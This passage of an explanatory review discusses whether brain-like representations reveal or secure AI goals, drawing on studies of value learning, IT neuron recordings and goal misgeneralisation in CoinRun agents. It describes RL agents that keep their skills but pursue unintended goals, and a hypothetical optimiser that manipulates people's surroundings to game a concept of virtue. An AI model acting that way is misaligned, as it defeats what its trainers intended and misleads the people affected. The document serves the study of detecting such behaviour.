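Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, applied the idea to values. They wrote 50 descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a coffee. People rated each action for morality, honesty, fairness and seven other qualities, and separately judged how similar the actions were. A simple learning agent repeatedly chose from ten actions at a time and received rewards based on the ratings. It used a fixed table of similarities, usually taken from a language model, to estimate the reward for actions it had not tried.

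Agents with more human-like similarity tables generally learned better. When they had to learn how moral actions were, the match between their table and human similarity judgements correlated at 0.63 with their average reward on 25 new actions. While learning, an agent that used people's own similarity judgements as its table chose an action rated below 50 out of 100 about 38 times in 1,000, compared with 594 times for an agent whose table was based on the length of the descriptions. But when agents had to learn how difficult the actions were, a closer match to people went with slightly lower rewards on new actions.

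These results are relevant to anyone who wants to teach a system human values, but the same representation would make the opposite values just as easy to learn. The agent's estimate for a new action has the form

ŷ = K₊ᵀK⁻¹y

where y lists the rewards for actions it has tried, K contains the similarities among those actions, and K₊ contains their similarities to the new one. If a trainer reverses the sign of every reward, every estimate reverses too. An agent that learns quickly not to steal could learn equally quickly to steal. Human-like representations therefore favour human-friendly goals only when the training rewards them, and Wynn and colleagues themselves call such representations helpful but not sufficient.

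Both studies also used people's judgements of similarity rather than brain recordings. A network's score on ventral-stream recordings might predict how easily it learns moral concepts, but that would need a separate test. Visual areas may represent images of a theft and a purchase similarly if both show a hand, a coin and a counter.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reviews several proposals for using brain data to make AI safer. One is to fine-tune AI systems on brain recordings, in the hope that they will learn from fewer examples and handle unfamiliar situations better. Another, aimed more directly at goals, is to infer the brain's loss and reward functions, partly by finding out which training tasks produce brain-like networks. Conwell and colleagues' results show a problem for this proposal, because networks trained on quite different tasks can get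 similar scores.

Mineault and colleagues don't assume that a more human-like system is safer. They point out that people wage war, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation, and they recommend copying selected properties such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. So even perfect similarity to a whole human brain wouldn't show that a system's goals were good.

### What fragile neurons might mean for values

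Guo and colleagues found that monkey IT neurons are about as easy to disturb as units in adversarially trained networks, and this finding has led to opposite conclusions about values. The optimistic argument starts from the fairly uniform structure of the cerebral cortex. If the areas that handle abstract ideas work like the visual areas, a person's concept of "good" may be about as fragile as a visual concept like "dog". Artificial networks already match the visual neurons in robustness, so a machine could plausibly learn a concept of "good" at least as robust as a person's.

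The pessimistic argument is that even if all of this is true, the concept could still fail when a powerful system optimises for it. The system might arrange someone's surroundings so that the person's brain responded as if to great virtue, while nobody else saw anything virtuous there. Matching human robustness would then give no protection, because human concepts would fail under the same pressure.

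The two arguments use different standards. A concept can be as robust as a person's and still be too fragile to use as a strong optimiser's target. Optimising for the median response of many people could help if each person's weaknesses were different. Longer viewing might also help, because the monkey saw each picture for only a tenth of a second and people often correct a first impression.

Both sides are extrapolating from vision to moral concepts, and similar anatomy is weak evidence for this. The experiment also measured how stable a representation is, which doesn't show whether an agent would act on it. For example, a robot could use an extremely robust concept of cruelty to be cruel.

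### What the animals were trying to do

We could learn more about goals from brain recordings if they showed how a goal changes the response to an image. Most recordings can't show this, because the subjects had no goal that involved what was in the pictures. The macaques in Conwell and colleagues' experiment received a reward for keeping their eyes on a point at the centre of the screen, whatever the photograph showed. The volunteers scanned for Storrs and colleagues' study pressed a button when an image repeated.

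*Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* (Fide, Muzellec and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 38 networks predicted IT responses during passive viewing and during an active task. The recordings came from two macaques, with 155 reliable sites in one and 109 in the other. The monkeys saw the same 1,320 images in both conditions, and in the active task they decided which object each image contained.

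Most such networks have learned to recognise objects, so the researchers expected better predictions during the recognition task, but the predictions were slightly worse. Accuracy fell much more for responses 170 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared than for those at 70 to 100 milliseconds. Later responses depend more on recurrent processing, which such networks capture poorly. When the researchers reversed the regression and predicted the networks' activity from IT responses, the two conditions did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.577).

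IT activity during the task was also a better predictor of which images the monkeys would get right than activity during passive viewing. The researchers learned how responses changed from passive viewing to the task, then applied the same change to the networks' activity. This made the networks better at predicting the monkeys' behaviour. Doing a task evidently adds something to IT activity that matters for choices and that the networks lack.

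The addition could be part of pursuing a goal, but it could also reflect attention, alertness or expectation of a reward. A more informative experiment would keep the images and the effort the same and reverse the animal's task, for example by rewarding it for choosing cars on some days and rejecting them on others. If IT responded the same way on both days, that would be direct evidence that two opposite goals can share a representation in a brain as well as in a network. Fide and colleagues regard the overall differences as modest and still consider large passive data sets useful, which is reasonable for studying perception.

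### Skilled agents that pursue the wrong goal

Artificial agents give clearer examples of good perception serving an unintended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

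They call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. Another of their agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. In both cases the reward during training was correct but was consistent with more than one goal.

*CoinRun* agents that move right and agents that seek coins need many of the same visual abilities, since both have to detect walls, gaps and enemies. Their representations might differ in whether they include coins, because an agent can't seek coins that it doesn't represent. But if we found coins in an agent's representation, we still wouldn't know whether it seeks, avoids or ignores them. An overall brain similarity score would be even less informative, since coins would be a tiny part of what it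 measured.

Two other papers reproduced this behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough to make the agent seek them throughout new levels. In *CoinRun* (2023), an ordinary agent ran past the coin, but an agent trained by a different method, which kept learning in the new levels without rewards, turned back for it. Small changes in training can therefore determine which goal an agent pursues, even when it plays the original levels competently either way.

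### Evidence that would distinguish goals

On the original training levels, a coin-seeking agent and a right-moving agent take nearly the same path, so watching them there gives a likelihood ratio close to 1, however many levels one watches. A single level with the coin in an unusual place can give much stronger evidence of which goal an agent has. Someone who wants to know an agent's goal should therefore list the plausible goals and look for situations in which they lead to different choices.

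Langosco and colleagues used this approach to test whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent kept going in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, which favours the second explanation.

The same experiment shows why examining only one part of an agent can mislead. These agents have a "critic" that estimates future reward and an "actor" that chooses moves. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, which seemed to make the wall the goal, but the actor went straight past it. A coin's presence did not clearly change the estimates. A researcher who inspected only the critic would have misidentified the goal behind the agent's moves.

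The readout is still worth examining because the agents with weights w and −w differ there. In a large network, the readout may have many layers and depend on the situation, so it is harder to interpret than a list of weights. The readout also has to be studied together with the current representation. When Braun and colleagues let a network's representation drift without changing its outputs, a decoder fitted at the start soon stopped working.

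Interventions can then test whether the agent uses the information a decoder finds. For CoinRun, a researcher could alter only the internal activity that represents the coin's position and see whether the agent changes course. If it turns towards the false position, its representation of the coin's position affects its choices. If it keeps moving right, the information may be present but unused, or the intervention may have missed another copy of it.

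Behavioural tests also have to separate a wrong goal from a lack of skill. Langosco and colleagues did this in a small grid world by comparing whether each path was better explained by an agent heading for some square or by a fixed set of movements with no goal. An agent that travelled efficiently to the goal's old position had a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7 per cent for one that got lost when its starting point moved. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each, which is manageable for squares on a grid but quickly becomes impractical in complex environments. Even a long series of tests can't distinguish between goals that lead to different choices only in untested situations.
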